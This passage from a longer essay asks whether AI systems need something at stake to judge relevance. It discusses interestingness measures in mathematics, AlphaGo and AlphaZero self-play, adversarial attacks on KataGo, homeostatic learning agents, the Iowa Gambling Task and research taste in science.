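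*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared measures of this sort with mathematicians' choices. One test used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors mark some theorems as main results. Given a random marked theorem and a random unmarked one from the same branch of mathematics, guessing would rank the marked one higher 50% of the time. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which can be computed without knowing what people like, ranked it higher 68.5% of the time. A combination of features available as soon as a theorem was proved reached 78.3%, with weights fitted to mathematicians' choices.

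The figure for the simple ratio modestly supports the idea that a general measure can partly match human judgment without copying it. Gangloff also gives counterexamples. A routine calculation can have a short statement and a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. Many recent systems nevertheless rely on one criterion. Among the 2026 systems Gangloff surveys, one uses this ratio, and others, such as the conjecture-generating agent Moonshine, rely on AI critics' verdicts.

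The results were weaker for definitions, which matter more here because a new definition can open a new domain. Ranking definitions by features available when they were written placed the main definitions higher only 60.9% of the time, and ranking them by how much later work used them did so 67.7% of the time. Gangloff found that a definition's form did not predict its later use, and suggests that an exploring system could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by what they make possible. Such a system would not have to recognise an important idea immediately, but it would still need a way to tell which uses were worthwhile.

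### Whether it matters who chose the measure

Critics of artificial curiosity can point to a human choice behind each of these results. Someone decided that a robot's final position mattered and its route did not, or that a game was a good setting for curiosity. Jaeger and colleagues could say that these systems are still in a small world, which people have framed through the reward. If so, curiosity still depends on borrowed human judgment, which now enters through the formula instead of case by case.

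One reply is that animals didn't choose their measures either. Natural selection made young animals investigate strange objects, and we still regard a kitten's curiosity as its own. If a measure that came from evolution can guide an animal through situations its ancestors never met, a measure won't necessarily fail in such situations just because it came from a designer.

I find that reply convincing as far as it goes.

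An installed curiosity can guide a system, but its designer may have chosen a bad one. Natural selection tested animals' curiosity over countless generations, in surroundings that nobody had arranged. An animal that watched leaves all day would have starved. Researchers have tested their artificial measures of curiosity on some games, mazes and branches of mathematics. This difference is a reason to test those measures far more widely, but it doesn't show that a system using them must have something to lose.

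Evolution may not support the case for stakes as strongly as it appears to, either. Lehman and Stanley cite biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who argue that selection was not the main cause of growing complexity in nature. Strong selection can prevent an innovation by eliminating the clumsy intermediate forms that lead to it. Lehman and Stanley call this view controversial. If it is right, the pressure to survive often narrows the search for new forms.

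Novelty search needed the outer walls that the open maze lacked. A defender of stakes could argue that the need to survive sets similar limits in nature by removing endless variations that lead nowhere. That is plausible, but survival may not be the only way to limit a search. Ordinary walls were enough in the maze, and the robots had nothing to lose by hitting them.

A harder problem for artificial curiosity is that some measure always remains fixed. EvoAbstract revises its measure of interestingness, but Gangloff points out that it judges each revision by a single criterion, the production of concepts. This may do no harm in a novel domain, because people usually want to learn how the domain works. In the alloy laboratory, a curious machine with the right instruments might well discover that the metal absorbs a pollutant in sunlight. But whether cleaner water is worth a shorter-lived hull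 is a question about a novel standard, and the machine's reward for its discovery doesn't depend on whether anyone drinks the water.

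## Go and chess programs that play beyond human precedent

Board games avoid the problem of a badly chosen measure because their rules define winning, but players must still work out which of the many legal moves deserve attention. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Programmers had written useful rules of thumb for chess, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that nobody found successful ones for Go. Strong Go programs had to learn what matters, at first from human games and later from games against themselves.

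### How self-play teaches a network where to look

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go entirely by playing itself. Its neural network takes in a position and gives two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy assigns each move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Both outputs are useless at first because training starts from random settings.

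The program improves on these guesses with a tree search, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network then estimates that position's value. At every step along the way, the program picks the move with the highest score:

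Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the policy's probability for it, and n is how often the search has tried it. N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant the designers set. The second part of the formula favours moves that the policy rates highly or that the search has neglected. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries, 84 of them on these two moves:

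| | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.17 |
| Move B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.40 |

The policy rated move A far above move B, but the program simulates B next because the few simulations of B so far have gone well. If they keep going well, B will get most of the remaining simulations and the program will probably play it.

The network then trains on the search's result. If B received 60% of the simulations, training raises the policy's probability for B from 5% towards 60%. It also moves the predicted value towards the actual result of the game. Training reduces the error (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. Here z is the result, v the predicted value, π each move's share of the simulations and p the policy's probability for that move. Since the search usually picks better moves than the policy alone, training on its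 choices tends to improve the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

In the final version, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. The designers supplied the rules, a scoring method, and the facts that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting it makes no difference. They didn't specify which shapes are strong or which parts of the board to play in first.

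### With and without human games

The original AlphaGo began with a sense of relevance borrowed from humans. According to Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo*, it studied 30 million moves by human experts and learned to predict them, then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version, says in a Google Arts & Culture feature that AlphaGo calculated a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a human playing that move. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game.

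AlphaGo had learned from people that hardly anyone would consider move 37. It had also learned from other sources that the move was likely to win, and it chose moves by their chance of winning. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, the blogger katbailey argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value in self-play, and that with different random events in training it might never have explored such moves. So AlphaGo's human training did not prevent it from discovering the move, but the discovery was not guaranteed.

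AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could learn Go without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute this to the program no longer being constrained by the limits of human knowledge. For a closer comparison, the researchers trained an identical network to predict experts' moves. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

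Learning first from human games does not handicap a program much if self-play follows. AlphaGo Master, which began with human games and then trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, won all 60 of its games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training, but Master also relied on features that people had designed, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games.

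AlphaGo Zero found many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It also learned what matters in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn them.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program that judged positions by features people had chosen. AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Dennett said a working system must ignore most possibilities without examining them. AlphaZero does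 this, though nobody told it which ones to ignore.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A program might win by calculating further than people can, without finding anything a person would recognise as important. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) examined AlphaZero's network for ideas that people lacked but could learn. They used positions where one version of AlphaZero and a clearly weaker one preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late.

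In each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines from its search. The network represents every position as a long list of numbers, z. They looked for a list of weights, v, with as few large entries as possible, such that v · z was at least as high at each step of the chosen line as at the same step of the weaker ones. If v measured how much space White controls, for example, White would have at least as much space at each step of the chosen line. They reversed the inequality to find ideas about what to avoid.

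Many of the concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it then found the right moves in new examples. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector, v, more accurately from the network's patterns for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The filter measures how well the network's patterns for human games can express a concept, so it cannot show that no player ever thought of the idea.

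Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

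Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so these figures amount to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions. It is modest evidence that people can learn these ideas, and somewhat stronger evidence that the ideas were not obvious, since some of the best players in the world missed three quarters of the moves at first.

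Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero has different "priors over the relevance of concepts" from people. Human players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety. AlphaZero puts less weight on the material value of pieces and more on space and activity. In one line from its search, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then continues developing. In another, White advances a pawn that was sheltering its own king, a plan that one grandmaster called "not natural".

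These concepts often combine chess ideas that players already knew, which someone could cite as evidence that recombination is enough. But players tended to avoid these combinations because they went against their principles, and AlphaZero learned by playing when to make an exception.

### What professional Go players changed

A larger body of evidence comes from Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They graded the moves with KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing itself and is much stronger than any person. They gave a move a lower grade the further its estimated chance of winning fell below that of the move KataGo rated highest.

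The quality of human play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves before these programs and about 0.09 points worse afterwards. These figures show that new moves nearly caught up with familiar ones, whereas Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that new moves overtook them.

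The professionals did more than memorise the programs' moves. Quality still rose when the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although almost every game had departed from known sequences by move 21. Because the researchers used KataGo to grade the moves, some of the rise may reflect players adopting the style of similar programs, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

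Even so, the result is a problem for the view that having something to lose is what reveals the important possibilities. Professionals had prize money and reputations at stake throughout those 66 years, yet they apparently improved most after studying with programs that had nothing at stake.

### Rings of stones that KataGo misjudges

Superhuman Go programs also make mistakes that a beginner can learn to avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then to surround the ring and capture it.

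The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time, once after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the trick against several more leading programs.

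Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, already adopted by KataGo's developer, was to start a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. For the second, the researchers added nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they built a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of the usual kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was causing the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each program. In the games below, the defending programs ran 65,536 simulations per move.

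| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds against changing adversaries | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these adversaries used rings. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and the rules then forbid it to recapture. This adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo running only 512 simulations per move. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and later ones have had more time to train on such positions.

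### Whether the blind spot comes from missing stakes

Someone who thinks a sense of relevance depends on having something at stake could say that KataGo lacks the sense of approaching danger that Di Paolo ascribes to living things. KataGo often showed almost no sign of detecting the threat until its ring of stones was one move from capture.

But an amateur who avoids this trap in a casual game has hardly anything to lose either. She avoids it because she can count the empty points next to a group, whatever its shape. KataGo's training already penalised every loss. KataGo could not have learned about rings from a heavier penalty, even deletion, if rings hardly ever decided its practice games.

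The defences are a more direct test of whether KataGo failed because it had nothing at stake, since they changed its training but not its stakes. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary once well under 1% of its training games started from positions with rings, so a lack of stakes cannot be what had kept it from handling those positions. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program whose only opponent has the same strength and habits may never explore whole classes of position.

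Missing variety is therefore the better explanation, but it is incomplete. After nine rounds against different rings, KataGo still lost to the next variation. To a person, the rings differ only slightly, and one explanation covers them all. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might solve this, but nobody has shown how large it would have to be.

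Those who argue that stakes matter have a stronger argument in what happened after each loss. KataGo fell for the same trick hundreds of times, while a professional who lost that way would review the game the same evening. KataGo lacked the ability to learn from a defeat after its training ended. Having something to lose might motivate a person to learn from defeat, but a programmer could also make KataGo update its network after every loss. Tseng and colleagues list this kind of defence among those still to try.

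An adversarial program found the weakness in KataGo through trial and error, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Professionals had studied with KataGo for years, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness.

### Cheap practice and a fixed goal

These programs show that a system can find what is relevant in unfamiliar situations without having stakes or human guidance about what matters. People had centuries of experience with Go, but the game was new to AlphaGo Zero. It was given the goal and had to discover everything else that mattered, including some things that were also new to people.

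It could do so partly because it could practise so quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while a person who played ten games of Go a day for 60 years would play about 219,000. The computing was expensive, since AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games, but a lost game harmed nobody and the next one could start at once. The alloy laboratory needs a month for every result, so even with a thousand tanks running side by side, 4.9 million tests would take about 400 years.

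The search also requires exact rules for what each move does to the board. AlphaGo Zero could look ahead because its designers had given it the complete rules. Nobody could have simulated the tanks by the window correctly before discovering that light mattered. Self-play is therefore poor evidence about domains where a system must learn from slow, costly experiments.

AlphaGo's goal was fixed too, as it is when a mathematician asks for a proof of a stated theorem. Move 37 was a surprising way to win, but nobody had to decide whether winning mattered. Hassabis writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. Because dull games can also be won, AlphaGo's reward for winning would not help judge whether a new game had those qualities.

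## Whether giving a system something to lose helps it cope with change

KataGo had nothing to lose, so its defeats cannot show whether having something to lose would have helped. Other researchers have built systems whose own condition depends on how well they perform. If a system needs something to lose to cope with unfamiliar situations, these systems should do better than ordinary ones when their environment changes.

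### A network that digits speed up or slow down

Man and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits that also alter its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. The network can "ingest" a digit, which applies the digit's effect, or reject it. If the rate is too low, the network keeps giving outdated answers, and if it is too high, each new example wipes out earlier learning. A bad choice can therefore make the network's later choices worse. They call the network homeostatic, after homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their internal condition within a range they can survive.

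In the settings they give as an example, the network makes such a choice once every 100 images. Suppose its learning rate is 0.005 and the next image is a 7:

1. The network labels the image "seven", so ingesting it would raise the rate by 0.0005, to 0.0055.
2. A copy of the network trains on the last 100 images at 0.0055 and then classifies them again. Suppose it gets 62 right.
3. Another copy does the same at 0.005 and gets 58 right.
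4. Because 62 is more than 58, the network ingests the digit and goes on training at 0.0055. If the first copy had got 58 or fewer right, the network would have rejected the digit.

The researchers created concept shift, a change in the link between input and answer, by picking two digits at random and swapping their labels. After a swap of zero and nine, the correct label for an image of a 0 was "nine", and images that used to lower the learning rate now raised it. At the fastest setting, they made 500 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images), or one for every 100 images. They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted at random, running each 20 times.

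With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only marginally worse at up to about ten swaps per epoch. At 500 swaps, the constant network fell almost to chance (10% for ten digits), while the homeostatic network kept improving. Results for the random network varied widely. The pattern was the same with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. When stable periods alternated with periods of rapid change, the homeostatic network had the best average accuracy. But it raised its learning rate quickly during rapid change and barely lowered it afterwards, which probably explains why it did relatively poorly in later stable periods.

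Both sets of images are simple, and the network never faced an unfamiliar kind of image, only new labels for old ones. The researchers also didn't compare it with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of each change during training. They argue that methods like Adam are poorly suited to a changing world because they rely on information from before the change, and this comparison would have tested that claim. The constant network also kept the starting rate of 0.005, so a higher constant rate might have closed part of the gap.

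Learning faster helps a system replace an old answer when someone keeps supplying the new one, as happened here with the labels. Faster learning would not have led the alloy laboratory to start recording light.

### Vulnerability or feedback

Man and colleagues credit the result to the network having "skin in the game". They argue that if it misreads a digit, it may also misjudge what the digit will do to it, so it has an incentive to read digits correctly. But in their published pseudocode, a misread digit can't harm the network in this way. It affects which learning rate the network tries next, because the change in rate depends on the label the network predicts, even when that label is wrong. If the network mistakes the 7 for a 1, it tries a rate of 0.0045 instead of 0.0055, and it adopts that rate only if a copy does better with it on recent images.

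Feedback about its own performance could therefore explain the network's whole advantage. A simple control could test this by keeping the network and the comparison between copies, but using a coin toss instead of the digits to decide whether to try a higher or a lower rate. That would remove the network's vulnerability to the digits. If it still coped as well with 500 swaps, vulnerability contributed nothing. It probably would, because half the digits raise the rate and half lower it, and the comparison determines which rate is kept. The randomly varying network doesn't settle this, because it lacked both the vulnerability and the comparison.

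Another version could make the network vulnerable. The true label would determine a digit's effect, and the network would have to decide without first testing that effect on a copy. If this version beat the coin-tossing one, that would be real evidence that stakes help. But it might well do worse. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines vulnerability as a loop in which an agent's bodily state affects its ability to maintain that state, so maintenance gets harder as the state worsens. Such a loop is a handicap unless the agent detects the decline early enough to correct it.

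Some designers have built agents that adjust to change without facing any danger. In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025), a rise in a variable called "stress" makes the agent learn faster until it has corrected the errors behind the stress. The design measures the agent's "discomfort" as half the squared distance between its internal state and a preferred one, which an engineer can calculate without putting the agent at risk.

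### Robots with inverted vision

An older experiment comes closer to the enactive idea of an organism that senses when it is nearing its limits. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo (2000) simulated robots that steered towards lights. Each artificial neuron had a normal range of activity, and its connections became easier to change when it left that range. An evolutionary program selected robots that could reach one light after another while keeping their neurons within range.

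Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision, so that their old way of steering towards a light took them away from it. Man and colleagues recount that the changes in the connections restored the robots' steering. The disturbance in a robot's own neurons was enough to start these changes, without any outside signal that its vision was inverted.

This is a good way to detect that something has gone wrong, but only if artificial evolution has tied calm neurons to successful steering. If a robot's neurons settled down while it faced a wall, nothing would trigger a change. Man and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier homeostatic machines, in which outside conditions had no necessary link to the internal values that designers chose to protect. The robots also did not risk their existence when their neurons left the normal range. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in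 the Organism*, returned to these models and asked whether a habit could count as a kind of self that goes beyond the organism. If it can, a robot might have something of its own to maintain without being mortal, which is a weaker requirement than the one Jonas drew from metabolism.

### Needs as rewards

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) worked out how bodily needs could guide learning. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and an ideal state called the setpoint. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. If an animal's setpoint is 37°C and its temperature is 36°C, a patch of sun that warms it by 0.7 degrees brings a reward of 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. At 37°C the same patch brings a reward of 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, so the sun is now something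 to avoid, although nothing outside the animal has changed.

They also prove that an animal that seeks these rewards will keep its body stable, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. In discrete steps, the total reward is

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, its starting drive, so it gets the most reward by keeping all later drives small. If it valued later rewards as much as immediate ones, it could make up for any deviation by reversing it at any later time, so it would have no reason to hurry.

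*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents this framework as a possible link to future work on autonomous robots. But the proof makes it harder to argue that stakes themselves improve learning, because a programmer can calculate the same rewards for a program with no body, and the program will learn the same behaviour. On this account, an animal's goals come from its needs, but it learns to achieve them through an ordinary learning method.

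An animal's need for a stable body temperature can make a cue worth learning about, but it doesn't let the animal anticipate a change in what the cue means. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's examples, experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to compensate when they noticed the cue. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Their compensation weakened only over several more sessions without alcohol.

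Some artificial signals of need seem to help agents cope with change. In *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026), agents with a "chronic" pain signal adapted faster to a changing environment than agents with a normal one. The pain is a weighted term in a formula for the agent's well-being, so this is evidence about which reward to give an agent and doesn't show that an agent has to be able to die to cope with change.

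### Simulated agents that can die

Other agents can have something to lose. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes one whose simulated survival depends on meeting three competing needs. It calls this a fundamental difference from language models, which "lack existential stakes". Two recent experiments help show what such stakes contribute.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) simulates a body in a virtual dish, steered by a controller with only 20 adjustable numbers. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When that lifetime runs out, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. No controller receives a score or any information about its remaining lifetime. The populations nevertheless learned to use a signal from the food and spent 68% to 86% of their time near the food, compared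 with 40.5% for the best constant push, which uses no sensors.

Shkolnikov then reversed left and right in the food signal, much as Di Paolo had inverted his robots' vision. Populations that could no longer adapt spent less than 1% of their time near food. Those that could adapt recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs. In a separate test, the food moved to a source that had previously been useless:

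| Time near food after the move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population still adapting | 80.2% | 54.0% | 71.5% |
| Population frozen | 43.3% | 17.3% | 19.8% |

Shkolnikov also ran a control in which controllers still mutated but food no longer affected how long they lasted. These populations never did better than the constant push. This control removes both the stakes and the only information a population gets about its success. A fairer control would give every controller the same lifetime and let the experimenter choose the parents by how long they had kept the body near food. If those populations recovered as well as the ones whose lifetimes depended on food, selection would be enough without a threat to survival.

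Another comparison suggests that how a population learns matters a great deal. In the adapting populations, mutation size could evolve, and it grew after the reversal. Shkolnikov also tried two versions in which mutation size was fixed. Their controllers depended on food in the same way, yet one version ended near zero in all three runs and the other reached 44%, 53% and 5%. Three runs are too few for a firm comparison, but they show that having the same stakes didn't guarantee recovery.

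Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, compared agents that all had to find food and water on a small grid and died if they ran out of either. One agent sensed all its needs equally well, with 65% of its readings correct. Another concentrated on whichever need it believed was most urgent, reading that one correctly 90% of the time and the others 57%. The second agent survived to the end of 41.4% of trials, compared with 19.9% for the first. An agent that concentrated on its least urgent need did worse than either.

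The researchers also let food turn to poison the moment an agent stepped on it. At the lowest rate of poisoning, the agent that attended to its most urgent need survived 55.7% of trials, and the one that divided its attention evenly survived 22.2%. At the highest rate, a 10% risk per visit to food, the figures fell to 8.4% and 4.3%. Attending to the most urgent need still helped, but much less. The designers had also written the rule for which need the agent attended to, so the agent did not learn this from having something to lose.

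### Patients who know which decks are bad

Antonio Damasio, one of the researchers behind the digit experiment, had earlier studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made poor decisions in daily life. Damasio proposed that people normally rely on "somatic markers" when they make decisions. In his account, these are learned emotional reactions, in the body or in the brain's picture of it, that mark an option as promising or dangerous.

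Bechara, Damasio and colleagues investigated this with a card game, which they describe in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). Players use play money and draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing how the decks differ.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
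| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually came to prefer C and D. Their skin also began to conduct electricity better, a sign of emotional arousal, just before they drew from a bad deck. In 1997 Bechara's team reported that both changes began before players knew which decks were bad. The patients showed no such arousal and kept choosing the bad decks, and several did so even after realising which decks were bad.

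In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the original questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", had missed much of what players knew. They asked 20 students more precise questions after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. Students who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better and give figures that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland concluded that good play could be explained without unconscious markers. They did not measure skin conductance, and they accept that the knowledge players reported may not have caused their choices.

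They also offer another explanation for the patients' choices. The patients may have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. The bad decks look best at first because deck B pays out repeatedly before its first huge loss. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients did about as well as other people. In a simpler game, patients with damage in the lower part of the frontal lobes could report that the rewards for two patterns had switched, but they kept responding the old way. This is concept shift in people and the closest human parallel to the swapped digits.

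Bechara and colleagues reply that dropping an old response requires a "stop" signal, which is itself emotional. They add that many of these patients do very well on a card-sorting test that also requires them to abandon an old rule. This reply preserves their hypothesis but makes it harder to test, because any failure to change course can now be attributed to a missing emotion. The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* remains critical of the idea that decisions normally depend on signals from the body.

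Even if Damasio is right, the game gives little support to the claim that only a system with stakes can tell what matters. Several patients had identified the bad decks and still drew from them, so they lacked a way of acting on what they knew. They also had as much to lose in life as anyone else.

Normal emotions also did not reliably lead healthy players away from danger. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, found that students who answered the original questions drew from deck B 27 times in 100 on average, almost as often as from deck D. Deck B's frequent wins attracted them despite its occasional heavy losses. Bechara and colleagues themselves report that patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people in certain tasks.

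## How human scientists judge what is important at the frontier

The decks in the card game paid out on a fixed plan that a player could learn within 100 draws, but scientists at the frontier must choose problems years before anyone can tell whether the choice was good. Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. If this taste comes from what scientists themselves stand to gain or lose, a machine without stakes may never acquire it, but a machine might learn it if scientists mostly learn it from one another.

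### Passion and commitment

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic case that taste depends on feeling. In *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research*, Polanyi (1958) points out that only a tiny fraction of knowable facts are of scientific interest. He holds that scientists pick out this fraction through "intellectual passions", and that without them research would spread into "a desert of trivialities". His example is Johannes Kepler's elation at finding a law that relates the size of a planet's orbit to how long the planet takes to complete it. Polanyi treats the elation as a judgment that the law is of immense scientific interest, and he insists that such judgments can be right or wrong.

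But if a passion can be wrong, its strength is a poor guide. Kepler was also devoted to the idea that the five regular solids, such as the cube, determine the spacing of the planets' orbits. The idea was false, but he never gave it up. He cared deeply about both ideas and had the same things at stake in each.

Polanyi's argument also does not connect taste to survival. He cites Wolfgang Köhler's observation that chimpanzees who discover a new trick enjoy repeating it, apart from any practical benefit. He sees this as an early form of the scientist's joy in discovery, which humans later extended to theories through language. On his account, chimpanzees cannot appreciate the beauty of a theory, even though they have lives to lose.

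Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, gave more practical advice in *You and Your Research* (1986). He describes joining some chemists at lunch and asking them what the important problems of their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important, and after that he was no longer welcome at the table. One of the chemists, Dave McCall, thought about the remark all summer and soon became head of his department. Hamming says that most great scientists are completely committed to their problems, keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them.

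Commitment, in Hamming's account, makes scientists work hard but doesn't direct them to important problems. Many of his friends worked at least as hard as he did and had little to show for it. He says that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, so time travel and antigravity were not important problems at Bell Labs, however valuable a solution would have been. Judging whether there is a reasonable way to attack a problem takes technical knowledge. Hamming also noticed that people who kept their office doors open got less done from day to day, but had a better idea ten years later of what was worth working on. He admits that he cannot prove the open doors were the cause. If they were, these people learned part of what mattered from those who interrupted them.

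Hamming's most useful claim is that ordinary scientists spend almost all their time on problems they themselves believe are unimportant. They resemble the patients who had worked out which decks were bad and kept drawing from them. If Hamming is right, a person can judge what is important without acting on that judgment, and commitment mainly affects whether they act. But his evidence is anecdotal, and he didn't count the committed scientists who chose badly.

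### What a scientist can have at stake

Suppose the technician who finds the heavy alloy sample throws it away. Her survival doesn't depend on that choice, but her career may, because her contract is up for renewal and the ranking of the alloys is due on Friday. Her reputation could rise if she discovers something, or fall if she spends a month investigating what turns out to be salt. She may also want to know why the metal gained weight.

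A scientist may be curious enough to stay late studying a sample that her contract gives her a reason to ignore. Evidence about one kind of stake therefore doesn't carry over to another. Jonas and Di Paolo based their arguments on survival, which is rarely at issue when a scientist chooses a problem. Haugeland's argument was about caring whether one's results make sense, which a person can do even without a job to lose.

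Hamming calls success and fame "sort of dividends" and says the value is in the struggle itself. He also thinks fame can spoil a scientist's judgment. When Walter Brattain shared a Nobel Prize for work on the transistor, he promised that it wouldn't change him, but Hamming says that within weeks he could work only on great problems. Hamming believes the same happened to Claude Shannon after he created information theory. In his view, both men neglected the small problems that grow into large ones because they had reputations to live up to.

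### Taste learned from teachers and colleagues

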